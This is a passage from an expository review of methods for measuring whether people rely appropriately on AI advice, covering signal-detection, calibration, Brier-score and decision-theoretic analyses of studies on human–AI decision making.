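*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during a colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Participants included dermatologists, other specialists and volunteers from online panels. The AI systems were right 77% of the time overall.

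People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was right (21% of all cases), people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they disagreed and the AI was wrong (13% of all cases), people kept their own right answer 80% of the time.

Those figures give an *H* of 0.34 and an *F* of 0.20, so d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63. On average, people were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, and they were quite reluctant to accept either. Berger and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each dataset but did not publish values for the whole pool, so these are rough estimates from their pooled averages, as are the figures in the next table. The table shows what would happen in 34 disagreements, with the AI right in 21 and wrong in 13.

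| Response to the AI's opposing answer | Right advice accepted (of 21) | Wrong advice accepted (of 13) | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject it | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| What people did | 7.1 | 2.6 | 52% |
| Always accept it | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| Same d′ as people had, with the best threshold | 19.1 | 10.6 | 63% |

People would have done better accepting every opposing answer than using their own judgment. With a d′ as low as theirs, even the ideal threshold is barely better than accepting everything. They could also have reached 62% while staying just as reluctant, but only if their d′ had risen from 0.43 to about 1.05.

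#### How much caution is right

The threshold that gives the least total harm is

best c = ln(*k* × wrong ÷ right) ÷ d′

where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right pieces of opposing advice, ln is the natural logarithm, and accepting wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice. If both errors are equally bad, the best c for the pooled data is ln(13 ÷ 21) ÷ 0.43, or about −1.1. People's actual threshold of 0.63 would be ideal if accepting wrong advice were about twice as harmful as rejecting right advice. What people did beats both always accepting and always rejecting when *k* is between about 1.3 and 2.7.

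So whether these people were too skeptical depends on how much harm each error does, which the pooled figures don't show. In a cancer diagnosis, the harm comes from missing a tumor or cutting out healthy skin, whether the doctor followed the AI or ignored it. A single *k* for "accepting wrong advice" would average over these two harms.

The best threshold also depends on how good the adviser is compared with the person. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues found that participants would have done much better by accepting more advice. When participants judged whether book reviews were positive, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. If their errors were independent, the AI would have been right in about 87% of disagreements about hotel reviews but only 42% of those about book reviews.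 Leaning toward rejecting the AI's advice would therefore have been a serious mistake with the hotel reviews but sensible with the book reviews.

A positive c therefore doesn't prove cynicism. Better evidence is whether c changes when it should, for example by being lower for people who are bad at the task. Berger and colleagues divided participants into high, middle and low performers, using the five datasets in which the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice. They found no systematic difference in c between the groups and concluded that people do not adapt their use of advice to their own skill. The low performers may not have known that they were bad at the task.

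#### How solid the pooled rates are

Four of the ten datasets lack judgments from the same person before and after the advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance by comparing a group that saw advice with a group that did not. Suppose 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI about a headline, but only 25% of people with advice do. The inferred acceptance rate is then 15 ÷ 40, or about 38%. When everyone in the group without advice already agreed with the AI, the researchers set the rate to zero. This counts cases without any initial disagreement as rejections, which makes people look more reluctant to accept advice than they were.

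The colonoscopy data may contain the opposite error. Doctors classified the same 504 video clips twice, at least two weeks apart, and had the AI's advice only the second time. People often change their minds about a difficult image without any advice, and some of those changes would have looked like accepting the AI's advice.

Averaging also makes people seem worse at discriminating. Two people with a d′ of 1, one very trusting (c = −1) and the other very suspicious (c = 1), have an average *H* of 0.62 and an average *F* of 0.38, which gives a d′ of only 0.62. If participants in the ten datasets differed much in their willingness to take advice, the typical person's d′ was higher than the pooled 0.43.

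### What a trust rating predicts

Asking people how much they trust an AI system takes much less work than recording thousands of decisions. But a trust rating shows that people rely on the system well only if higher trust goes with accepting more of its right advice and no more of its wrong advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested the link between trust ratings and decisions. Participants answered 30 questions per session. For each question, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 members of the public answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written lists of symptoms. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how often it was right. It was right 71% of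 the time for the doctors and one science group, and 64% of the time for the other science group, whose AI was also overconfident.

Srinivasan and Thomason then compared each decision in the cases of disagreement with the trust rating the person had given just before it. When trust was higher, people switched to the AI's answer more often (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups). They accepted wrong advice more often (0.50 to 0.78) and rejected right advice less often (−0.74 to −0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

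Higher trust thus reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as a change in acceptance bias would. The doctors accepted 32% of right diagnoses at low trust and 8% of wrong ones at every trust level except high, which together give a d′ of 0.94 and a c of 0.94. They accepted 60% of right diagnoses at every level except low and 26% of wrong ones at high trust, which give a d′ of 0.90 and a c of 0.20. These estimates are rough because the trust levels in each pair do not match exactly, but if they are about right, higher trust lowered the threshold a long way and left discrimination about the same.

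This result is unsurprising because the researchers drew the AI's errors at random for each question in the simulation. A rating based on the previous questions could therefore contain no information about whether the next answer was right. The same is broadly true of any rating of a source as a whole. A rating that tracks acceptance bias is still useful, because the bias should depend on how good the source is. But judging whether the bias is too high or too low requires comparing it with the best threshold for that source.

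The correlations are also less impressive than they look. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust level, from 0 to 10, and averaged the switching rate at each level. Averaging removes most of the randomness in single decisions, so a correlation of 0.9 across 11 averages does not mean that a trust rating predicts the next decision well. Pooling everyone's decisions also mixes differences between people with changes in each person's trust. If some people always gave a 9 and switched often, while others always gave a 3 and seldom switched, the correlation would be strong even though nobody's trust changed.

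Asking people to rate their trust does not seem to have changed their behavior. In the science task with the 71% AI, those who gave ratings rejected 41% of right advice and accepted 35% of wrong advice, compared with 42% and 37% among those who did not. For the group that gave ratings, d′ was 0.63 and c was only 0.08. They were far less reluctant than those in the ten pooled datasets, perhaps because they learned the right answer after every question and saw that the AI was often right when they were wrong.

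Researchers also often measure behavior in ways that cannot show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Both figures rise whenever people accept more advice, whether that advice is good or bad.

### One behavior, several error rates

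Even studies that count over-reliance and under-reliance directly can report very different numbers for the same behavior, because they divide by different totals. Srinivasan and Thomason divide by the number of times that wrong advice (for over-reliance) or right advice (for under-reliance) contradicted the person's first answer. A definition listed by Raees and Papangelis divides by all disagreements. The older approach divides by all wrong (or right) advice, including advice that matched the first answer. The table applies all three definitions to the pooled figures of Berger and colleagues, assuming that people never change an answer that the AI agrees with.

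| Errors as a share of | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing advice that was right (or wrong) | 66% | 20% |
| All disagreements | 41% | 8% |
| All advice that was right (or wrong) | 18% | 55% |

People are too skeptical of AI by the first two definitions and too credulous by the third. Most of the 55% are cases where the person and the AI had independently made the same mistake. A headline that people "accept more than half of AI's wrong answers" could be true under the third definition, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about whether AI had misled anyone.

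Very low error rates need the same scrutiny. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems that other people had built for the event. On the relevant questions, each team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%. Those rates make the teams' judgment look nearly perfect compared with the 66% and 20% in the pooled data.

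Most of the cases behind these rates gave the teams little opportunity to go wrong. The 1.7% is a share of the 666 cases in which the team started with a right answer. In 604 of them, at least one AI system also gave that answer, and the team switched to a wrong answer only about 3 times. In the other 62, neither system gave the team's answer, and the team gave up its right answer 8 times, or 12.9%.

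The 3.9% is a share of the 998 cases in which the team started with a wrong answer and right help was available. In 820 of these, the team was unsure or had no answer, so it had no firm answer to defend. When teams were confident in their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the right one 16.9% of the time.

The same data show that an AI system's agreement can affect people. In 31 cases, one system repeated the team's wrong answer while the other offered the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), compared with 2% of cases in which neither system had supported it. The number of cases is small, but the difference is large. It suggests that a chatbot that confirms a mistake can do harm by making people dismiss a correction from another source. Experiments with a single adviser cannot detect this effect, because the researcher would see only that a person was wrong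 at both the beginning and the end, and would have to discard the case.

### Where the measures can mislead

#### Few errors and lopsided errors

When an AI adviser is very accurate, researchers have few wrong answers from which to measure the false-alarm rate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who answers 100 questions will see only about five wrong answers, and may agree with two of them. That leaves three cases, so the measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Researchers can ask many more questions or plant extra errors. However, planting errors makes the AI less reliable than the one people actually use, and participants may notice and become more cautious.

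The pattern of an AI's errors matters as well as their number. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people judge whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI system. One version of the system was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases (class imbalance). The skewed version disrupted people's ability to rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that when much of the advice names the same disease, people find it hard to tell good advice from bad and may come to see all of it as invalid.

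A low score for discrimination may therefore come from the kind of errors an AI system makes rather than from a weakness in its users. This makes it hard to compare groups that used different systems, even if the systems were equally accurate. With three possible diseases, the person and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong, and neither of Schemmer's ratios counts such cases.

Comparing hit rates between people with different levels of skill can also be unfair, because the hit rate leaves out questions they got right unaided. The questions an expert gets wrong are likely to be hard or deceptive. Novices also get easy questions wrong, and may recognize the right answer as soon as they see it. An expert can therefore have a lower hit rate than a novice.

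#### Unequal spread

The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of right advice vary as much as impressions of wrong advice. Suppose that impressions of wrong advice have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while impressions of right advice have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because some right answers are obvious and others look absurd. A person who accepts anything above 0.5 gets a d′ of 0.83. If they become stricter and accept only what is above 1.5, their d′ rises to 1.17, even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A warning that only made people more suspicious could therefore appear to improve their judgment. Researchers can check the assumption by asking people how confident they are in each piece of advice, which gives several thresholds per person instead of one.

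#### Knowing the subject or judging the AI

A high d′ does not show that someone understands when to trust an AI system. A historian who sees a wrong date in a chatbot's answer will reject it, and would also reject it in a textbook or from a stranger. The historian uses knowledge of history to tell right advice from wrong, and may have no idea how reliable the chatbot is.

A study by Berger and colleagues provides good evidence that this happens. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and an AI system answer separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Although the second person never saw the AI's answer, their own answer matched it 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. From these figures, the same formulas give a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31.

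People who had not seen the advice therefore "discriminated" between right and wrong advice about as well as people who had seen and considered it (d′ = 0.43). They can only have done so by knowing something about skin lesions or headlines. They also gave more right answers, about 62% compared with 52%, because they had no earlier answer to defend and so agreed with the AI more often. The comparison is imperfect, since the people who received advice had already answered and, in these cases, disagreed with the AI. Still, a d′ of this size is not evidence that anyone was judging the AI.

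Teams in the quiz tournaments also seem to have relied mainly on knowledge of the subject to tell right advice from wrong. When a team was confident of its first answer and neither AI system supported it, the team stuck with a wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and abandoned a right one in 8.9%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.7, though the formula fits loosely because teams had two suggestions to choose from. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted how teams chose when they revised their answers. Where the AI systems had not settled the matter by agreeing with each other, teams relied on their own knowledge of the subject in 75% of cases, and were right in 91% of those. They seldom relied on what they knew about the systems, citing a system's reputation in 4% of cases and its confidence score in another 4%.

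Researchers can measure how well people judge the AI itself by making them decide whether to trust it before they see its answer. On some tournament questions, any player, human or AI, could answer as soon as they were ready, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Before such a question, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. The players had not yet heard the question, so they had to go by the AI's record and the theme of the round rather than their own knowledge of the answer.

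Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the muting. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their AI teammates left on, capturing 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The teams muted less when an AI system had recently been accurate, and more on topics where the systems were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had already lost the team points. The ninth team, one of the stronger ones, muted its AI teammates too much and missed out on points the AI would have won.

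## Comparing people's confidence with the AI's accuracy

Someone who thinks an AI's answer is 55% likely to be right may accept it, and so may someone who is certain it is right. Their decisions are the same, but one of them may be badly mistaken about how accurate the AI is. Researchers can detect the difference by asking after each answer, "How likely is it that this answer is right?" They can compare the replies directly with the AI's accuracy, since both are percentages.

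A single judgment shows little about whether a person's confidence matches the AI's accuracy. If someone is 70% confident in an AI's answer and it turns out to be wrong, 70% may still have been a fair estimate, since three in ten such answers should be wrong. Researchers therefore collect many judgments and count how often the answers rated at about 70% were right.

### The calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort the judgments into bins by stated confidence, such as 60–80% and 80–100%. For each bin they plot the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. If people are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence in the AI, and points above it show underconfidence.

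The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the judgments:

ECE = sum over bins of (judgments in bin ÷ all judgments) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a person judges 100 of an AI's answers. They give 40 of them a 95% chance of being right, and 32 of those (80%) are right. They give the other 60 a 60% chance, and 42 of those (70%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12. But the person's average confidence is 74%, the same as the AI's accuracy, because they overrated the first group and underrated the second by amounts that cancel out in the average. The ECE adds the two errors together because it ignores their direction, so it can't show whether someone trusts an AI too much or too little.

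### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Researchers can pay people according to this score without tempting them to exaggerate. If a person believes the probability is *q* and says *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

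Grouping the judgments by the percentage the person stated splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration is the average squared gap between the stated percentage and the share of answers that were right in each group. It measures error, so 0 is perfect.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. It is higher when the person's percentages sort the answers into more and less reliable groups.
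- Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's overall accuracy. It depends only on the AI.

The table compares five people's confidence in the answers of a hypothetical AI. The AI is right 80% of the time, so uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Half of its answers are on topics where it is right 98% of the time, and the other half are on topics where it is right 62% of the time. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

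| What the person says (strong topics / weak topics) | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 98% / 62% | 0 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.78 |
| 68% / 32% | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.218 | 0.78 |
| 62% / 98% | 0.130 | 0.032 | 0.257 | 0.22 |

The person who always says 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which answers to doubt. They could have read the figure in an advertisement without looking at any answers, so good calibration doesn't prove that someone knows when to doubt the AI. The person who says 98% and 62% is just as well calibrated and can also tell the AI's strong topics from its weak ones, which lowers their score to 0.128.

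The person who says 68% and 32% takes 30 points off everything. They rank the answers as well as the best judge in the table, but have a worse Brier score than the person who always says 80%. A researcher who looked only at the total Brier score would miss that the first person needs to hear how accurate the AI is overall, while the second needs to learn which topics it handles badly.

The last person is more confident in the AI on the topics where it is less accurate, but still gets the maximum score for resolution because their percentages separate the answers into better and worse groups. Their AUC of 0.22 shows the mistake because it is below 0.5, the value expected from chance.

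Brier scores from different AI systems can't be compared. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a person who reports 95% confidence every time scores 0.0475, far better than the most discerning person in the table.

People seem to have trouble adjusting their confidence in an AI by topic. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. That expectation would push people toward giving the same confidence percentage for every topic.

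#### Calibrated models that can't sort their answers

AI models have the same two problems with confidence in their own answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task. GPT-4.1 was right 53% of the time but assigned its choices an average probability of 97%. Rescaling these probabilities cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16 but left the AUC almost unchanged (0.64 before, 0.62 after). The Brier score fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which is no better than the 0.25 that would result from giving every placement a probability of 53%, the model's overall accuracy.

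A company can reduce a chatbot's errors by having it withhold doubtful answers, but the chatbot will also withhold some right ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal is wrong 25% of the time. To lower its error rate to 5%, it must also discard more than half of its right answers.

### What people think language models know

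*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini for short-answer trivia questions.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the highest probability among the letters A to D as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

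Participants never saw these numbers. Each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose hard questions so that people would have to judge from the explanation rather than from their own knowledge. This worked, since participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

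In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations. These people's confidence matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
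| ECE, people reading normal explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE, people reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people reading normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The discrimination gap was large for all three models. People would have rated a right answer higher than a wrong one about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 75 to 78% for the models. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at this.

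The calibration gap was less consistent. It was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o was itself miscalibrated (underconfident). People still overestimated the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers more than the model's own confidence did.

#### How the choice of questions matters

Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get an even spread of model confidence, they included many questions that the model was unsure of. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 from which they came. A participant who correctly expected 85% accuracy on ordinary trivia would therefore have overestimated accuracy on this set by 22 points. The model's confidence should have remained about as well calibrated, because the researchers used that confidence to select the questions. An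 answer it gave at 60% confidence, for example, should have been about as likely to be right in the selected set as in the full set.

This can't explain the results for PaLM 2, which got 50% of the selected questions right and 51% of the full set. People were worst at judging its accuracy. They may have expected more of it because they were used to easier questions, but their low AUC would still need another explanation.

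Participants also received a flat payment of $5 or $8, so a careless estimate cost them nothing. The researchers calculated the ECE for each group as a whole because 40 judgments are too few for a reliable curve. Individual mistakes in opposite directions may therefore have canceled out.

#### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

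People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But their AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrases, and the data fit "no difference" about four times as well as a difference. Longer explanations therefore worked like a shift in bias toward accepting answers.

Newer experiments have found similar effects on people's confidence in their own conclusions. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), confidence rose after AI advice in every rhetorical style, including the styles that didn't make people more accurate. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, although their confidence had risen. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, people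 would have been right much more often by copying its answers.

#### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues had each model explain its answers in three tones: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step. To work out what would have happened if the tone had always matched the model's own confidence, they kept only the judgments where it happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept judgments of "not sure" explanations where the model's confidence was 65% or less, and of "sure" explanations where it was above 75%.

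Matched wording narrowed both gaps, as the table shows. The table somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers picked the cutoffs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.20 and the AUC 0.65, still better than with normal explanations. Results were similar in a further experiment, in which 81 people read the multiple-choice models' normal explanations rewritten in the three tones.

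Participants did not answer more questions correctly, though. Learning that an answer was probably wrong didn't give them a better one, and they had little knowledge of their own to use instead. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the answer.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's discrimination because it gave them some of the model's own information. This doesn't mean they had become better judges of the model, since they also followed the tone when it was assigned without regard to the model's confidence. If a company trained its chatbot to sound sure of everything, the same people would probably believe it.

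### Evidence from newer studies

Steyvers' three models are now old. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked a related question with a much larger sample. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of generative AI, a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The researchers had prepared a right and a wrong answer for each of three topics, gardening, physics and medicine. The wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, multiplied force by mass to get acceleration, and gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

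On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, the AUC is about 0.55, which is close to chance and a little below the figure from Steyvers and colleagues. This may understate people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because each person rated only one answer. Some people rate everything highly, which adds noise to a comparison between different people.

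The study isn't a replication, it covers only three pairs of answers, and its 1-to-5 ratings can't be used to plot a calibration curve. But it suggests that everyday experience with chatbots hasn't made wrong answers easy to spot, at least when they are fluent and the reader can't look anything up.

People can also interpret percentages differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about confidence labels on chatbot answers, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings in the same interview. A study participant who rates a long answer at 80% may likewise mean that 80% of it is true, and a researcher would then be wrong to score the rating as an 80% chance that the whole answer is true.

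*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and two models had better Brier scores than the one human tester.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence may also be harder than Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggests, because they had access to the models' internal probabilities, which most chatbot users never see. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions these probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence that models expressed in words. Readers who see only the words therefore miss some information about when the model is likely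 to be wrong.

### An ideal user of the same information

Even a person with sensible beliefs will sometimes accept wrong advice because it looked good. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual practice of counting every such case as over-reliance. They instead compare people with an ideal user who has the same information and uses it as well as possible.

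Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, so either the person or the AI is always right. Sixty questions ask which of two cities is larger, and the AI is right on 80% of these. Forty ask whether a citation is genuine, and the AI is right on 30% of these. Each right answer is worth one point. Questions where the two agree don't matter, because they add the same amount to every total.

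The *rational baseline* is the score from always following either the AI or the person, whichever is right more often overall. The AI is right on 60 questions (48 about cities and 12 about citations) and the person is right on the other 40, so the baseline is 60.

The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal user, who follows the AI on cities (48 right) and the person's own answers on citations (28 right), for a total of 76. This is 16 points above the baseline, the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of sticking with the better one. The ideal user follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate level of reliance.

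*Behavioral performance* is what the real person achieves. Suppose they follow the AI on 30 city questions and 10 citation questions, chosen without any further insight. They get 24 city questions and 3 citation questions right by following it, and 6 city questions and 21 citation questions right by keeping their own answers, for a total of 54.

The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as this person did, 40 times. To reach that score, a user would follow the AI on 40 city questions (32 right) and keep the person's own answers on the other 20 (4 right) and on all the citations (28 right), for a total of 64.

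The person's shortfall of 22 points then splits in two, with each part divided by the 16 points at stake:

- reliance loss = (76 − 64) ÷ 16 = 0.75
- discrimination loss = (64 − 54) ÷ 16 = 0.625

The person loses 12 points by following the AI too rarely and 10 by following it on the wrong questions. Someone who followed it 60 times, on 36 city questions and 24 citation questions, would have no reliance loss. They would still get only 52 right, because they followed it at the same rate on both topics.

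The ideal user also accepts 12 wrong answers about cities and rejects 12 right ones about citations. The usual measures would give this user an over-reliance rate of 30% (12 of 40) and an under-reliance rate of 20% (12 of 60), although nobody with the same information could do better.

#### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments, including one in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it more often than the ideal user would, but found that this explained little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have barely helped these people.

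In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user could hardly improve on always following it. The task therefore gave people almost no chance to show whether they could tell good advice from bad.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is some evidence that asking people to answer first changes how they use advice.

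#### How much the ideal user knows

The method requires working out what an ideal user could have known, which is easy with two invented topics but hard with real questions. Each hotel review is different, so there is no record of how often the AI is right on identical reviews. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating the observed outcomes as if the ideal user could have predicted them, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and using each group's average.

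The upper limit amounts to giving the ideal user hindsight, which in the example would let them get all 100 questions right. The reliance loss would become 0.5 and the discrimination loss 0.65, so failing to tell cases apart would look like the bigger problem. Guo and colleagues present the upper limit in their main results and report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

The discrimination loss also doesn't show why a person followed the AI on the wrong questions. They may have misjudged the AI or themselves, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the two. It would help to ask people to estimate, for each question, the probability that the AI is right and the probability that they are right themselves.

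### What stakes change

As in the example of the four users, suppose that rejecting a right answer does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*k*, and rejecting it an expected harm of *p*. Accepting is better only when

*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

The answer needs to be more than 50% likely to be right when *k* = 1, and more than 91% likely when *k* = 10. The table shows what happens when two people from the Brier example use the rule correctly. One says 80% to everything, and the other says 98% or 62% depending on the topic.

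| *k* | Probability needed | Harm per 100 answers, always says 80% | Harm per 100 answers, says 98% or 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 (accepts all) | 20 (accepts all) |
| 10 | 91% | 80 (rejects all) | 41 (accepts half) |
| 60 | 98.4% | 80 (rejects all) | 80 (rejects all) |

At very low or very high stakes, the more discerning person does no better, because both people treat every answer the same way. Discernment helps only when *k* is between about 1.6 and 49, because the rule then separates the strong topics from the weak ones.

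To tell a cynic from someone who rejects every answer because of the stakes, researchers need to ask people how likely the AI's answer is to be correct, as well as whether they accept it. They also need to vary the stakes while keeping the answer the same. If people give lower probabilities as the stakes rise, they are letting the consequences affect their judgment of whether the answer is correct.

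Warren and colleagues' results suggest this but don't establish it. People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the gardening and physics ones, and trusted them less. The cause may be the stakes or a belief that chatbots are worse at medicine, and the same uncertainty applies to the extra care people report about health and politics. The medical answers were also the only ones that advised consulting a professional, which may have raised doubts. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same answer about a drug dose and telling half that it was for a quiz and half that a patient would take the dose.

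Experiments by Wang, Lu and Yin, reviewed in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), suggest that stakes influence how people calibrate their trust. People also may not weigh probabilities and harms as the formula requires. According to prospect theory, a standard account of how people deal with risk, they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and give small probabilities too much weight. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) added a correction based on this theory to a calibrated model, and people made better decisions. But if an AI displays 90% instead of the true 80% because people act more sensibly on 90%, anyone who takes the number literally will be miscalibrated.

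People can often check an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the answers are about medicines, *k* is 10, and a call to a pharmacist settles whether an answer is right but adds 0.3 units to the caller's total. The person who always says 80% should then call about every answer, which reduces their total from 80 to 30. The more discerning person should accept the answers on strong topics and call about the rest, for a total of 25. Being able to check therefore reduces the discerning person's advantage from 39 units to 5.

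## Whether trust follows reliability when reliability is changed

A person's trust can match an AI system's accuracy by chance. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust requires that reliability cause the trust. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to advisers of different accuracy and checking whether people with more accurate advisers rely on them more.

If one adviser is always right and the other always wrong, people may follow the first more often only because they can recognize right answers from their own knowledge. Researchers therefore let the advisers differ in accuracy at first, then have both give advice of the same quality. Any difference in how often people accept the later advice must come from the advisers' track records.

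### Stated and observed accuracy

People can learn how accurate a system is from a published figure (stated accuracy) or by seeing its results (observed accuracy). *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) separated the two in three experiments with 3,793 people. For each of 40 speed dates, participants predicted whether a dater would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. After the first 20, a screen showed how often they and the model had been right.

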